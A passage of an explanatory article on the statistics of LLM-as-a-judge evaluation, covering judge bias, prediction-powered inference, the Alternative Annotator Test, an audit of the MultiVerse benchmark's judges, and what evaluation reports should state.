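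*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a model judge reversed the ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same judge error rates for both models made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

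The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures judge quality with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before sharing error rates between them. This requires human labels from every system, so sharing saves less labelling. Sharing may still be unsafe when the systems have similar J values. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and J showed no clear difference between them, yet the shared correction still made Gemma appear significantly worse.

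### Adding a few human labels to many model verdicts

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption of shared error rates by using human labels from the system under test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it for scientific data in general. For a success rate, the estimate is

judge's average on many items + average of (human − judge) on a few items

where each verdict counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

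Suppose the legal judge grades 1,000 answers, and both the judge and people grade 200 others. If all the rates match the table, the judge's average is 62.1%, and adding the average difference of 9.9 points gives an estimate of 72.0%.

The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add. The variance of the judge's average is 0.621 × 0.379 / 1,000, or 0.000235. The difference is +1 for 10.8% of answers, −1 for 0.9% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.117 − 0.099², or 0.107. Dividing by 200 gives the variance of the average difference, 0.000536. The standard error is the square root of the total, 2.8 points. With the 200 human labels alone, it would be √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or 3.2 points.

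The 1,000 extra verdicts are therefore worth about 61 human labels, which isn't much. A refinement called power tuning can get more out of them. It changes the estimate to

human average on the few + λ × (judge's average on the many − judge's average on the few)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. Here, a λ of about 0.58 gives the smallest standard error. The table compares the methods using the same 200 labeled answers and 1,000 verdicts. The last column shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision.

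| Method | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.2 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.3 points | 183 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.8 points | 261 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.58 | 2.3 points | 383 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of the system's success rate. It makes sense mainly when a developer wants to reuse old labels for a new system. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each system. Even if the judge's error rates were identical for both systems, adding the first system's 9.9-point correction to the second system's 50% would give 59.9%, when the true rate would be 57.2%.

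The saving is larger when the judge's verdicts correlate more strongly with human labels and greatly outnumber them. With unlimited verdicts and the best λ, each human label is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is that correlation. For the legal judge, ρ is 0.76, so 200 human labels could be worth at most about 470. At a correlation of 0.9, they could be worth up to about 1,050.

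A weak judge replaces few human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences on 68.34% of chatbot comparisons. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, would be about 0.37. Even with unlimited verdicts, 200 human labels would then give an estimate only as precise as about 231 human labels alone. With λ, the weight on the judge's verdicts, set to 1, the estimate would be less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. Without tuning, poor predictions can reduce efficiency, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes them as merely failing to improve it.

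The method requires the labeled items to be drawn at random from the same kind of items as the unlabeled ones, so a developer can't label only the easy or suspicious ones. The judge must also be developed without using the labels that go into the estimate. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 labels, the measured difference between the judge and the human labels will be smaller than the difference on new items.

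In Fiedler's biology comparison, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead with both judges tested, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true difference was 4.8. With Mistral Large as the judge, the confidence interval ran from 5.9 to 23.7 points, just missing the true difference. An unlucky sample of labeled questions may explain the overestimate, since a method that gives a poor judge little weight depends mostly on that sample.

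### Can the judge take an annotator's place?

Both methods estimate a rate, but a developer may also need to know whether a model can label individual items. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether the model represents a panel of people at least as well as a member of that panel does. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

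The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it compares how well the judge and the left-out annotator match the remaining annotators. Let ρ_J be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that annotator, and ρ_A the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats the annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that

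ρ_J > ρ_A − ε

The allowance ε reflects a model's lower cost. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after correcting for multiple tests.

For example, suppose the judge and one annotator tie on 80 of 100 answers, the judge does better on 12, and the annotator does better on 8. Then ρ_J is 0.92 and ρ_A is 0.88. The judge's four-point lead could easily be chance, so it wouldn't win with ε = 0. With ε = 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.78. The judge is 14 points above that, or about three standard errors, so it wins.

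A judge slightly worse than the annotator can also win. If the annotator did better on 12% of answers and the judge on 8%, a sample of 300 would be enough for the judge to win with the same allowance. A pass therefore means the judge isn't much worse than a typical member of this panel, and ε sets how much worse is acceptable.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompt. The later *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about the typical judge. It tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether they passed depended mainly on the dataset, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

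Omar and colleagues used a new version of the test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement with the model included may fall to 0.56. They recommend the test only when people's own agreement is at least 0.2. The law students who rated human-rights analyses had an alpha of 0.09, which is below that minimum.

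Neither version tests whether the judge errs more in one direction than the other, as the SLR-Eval judges did. A developer who plans to publish a rate should therefore still estimate the correction after the judge passes.

### An audit of MultiVerse

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much judge errors changed the success rate in its own benchmark. Agents carry out tasks in simulated versions of 35 services, such as adding a customer's order to a spreadsheet and sending a confirmation. A program checks the final state of the databases. Up to three model judges then check the changes to the databases, the agent's final message, and whether the agent followed any special instructions. Each judge takes the majority of three verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies.

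Human reviewers examined 200 attempts.

| Judge of | Agreement with reviewers | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 97.5% | 5 of 86 | 0 of 114 |
| Final message | 92% | 6 of 38 | 2 of 62 |
| Instructions | 100% | 0 of 47 | 0 of 53 |

Replacing the judges' verdicts with the reviewers' turned six successes into failures and two failures into successes, so the success rate fell from 44% to 42%. The effect was small partly because a wrong pass changes the outcome only if the attempt passes all the other checks.

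The two-point shift has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the judges could be overstating success by nearly five points or understating it by one. The reviewers' 42% also depends on the program's checks, which Yang and colleagues left unchanged. An earlier version of that program wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1% of attempts.

The audit may also have missed some errors. Reviewers saw the judge's verdict and explanation before giving their own, which can pull them towards agreement. A second reviewer saw and checked each assessment. A third checked every case that the first two had labeled as a judge error, along with other flagged cases, so claims that the judge was wrong got more scrutiny than claims that it was right.

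A separate check covered 180 of the instruction judge's decisions on individual instructions, starting with an AI-assisted review that hid the judge's verdicts. It found 11 errors, all cases where the judge had wrongly marked an instruction as failed, whereas the main audit had found no errors by this judge. Hiding the verdicts may not explain the difference, because this check's sample deliberately included as many failures as passes from every category.

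The audit's main limitation for comparing agents is that it has only four attempts for each combination of model and agent software, too few to show whether the judges favour some models over others. It also leaves out GPT 6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two models with the highest average success rates, because the researchers added them later. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 65.3% and Claude Fable 5 averaged 65.0%, so a small difference in the judges' errors on these two models could reverse their order.

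### What a report should state

To interpret a success rate, readers need to know who judged the attempts, what they saw, how many people judged each item, how well those people agreed, every kind of error the judge made, and how the researchers settled disputes. The legal study and the MultiVerse audit provide most of this.

| | Legal study | MultiVerse audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Two of the researchers | An outside company's quality-control team |
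| What they saw | The question, the official answer and the relevant laws | The task, the attempt, and one judge verdict with its explanation |
| People per item | Two, working independently | Two, the second seeing the first's assessment, and sometimes a third |
| Agreement between people | Kappa of 0.88 | No independent second rating to compare |
| Judge's errors | All four cells, as percentages | Counts of both kinds of error for each judge |
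| How they settled disputes | Not stated | Discussion, then a third reviewer for judge errors and flagged cases |

Counts are more useful than percentages. The legal study's 0.9% could represent one answer or eight, and the uncertainty in the judge's specificity depends on which. With the four counts, readers can also calculate the correction and its margin of error.

Fiedler adds that a report should specify whether the published rate is raw or corrected, which method produced it, and whether the human labels came from the same system. It should specify what the confidence interval covers, because an interval based only on the number of test items leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. A report comparing systems should give the judge's error rates for each one. If those rates clearly differ between systems, or the judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather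 than choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.
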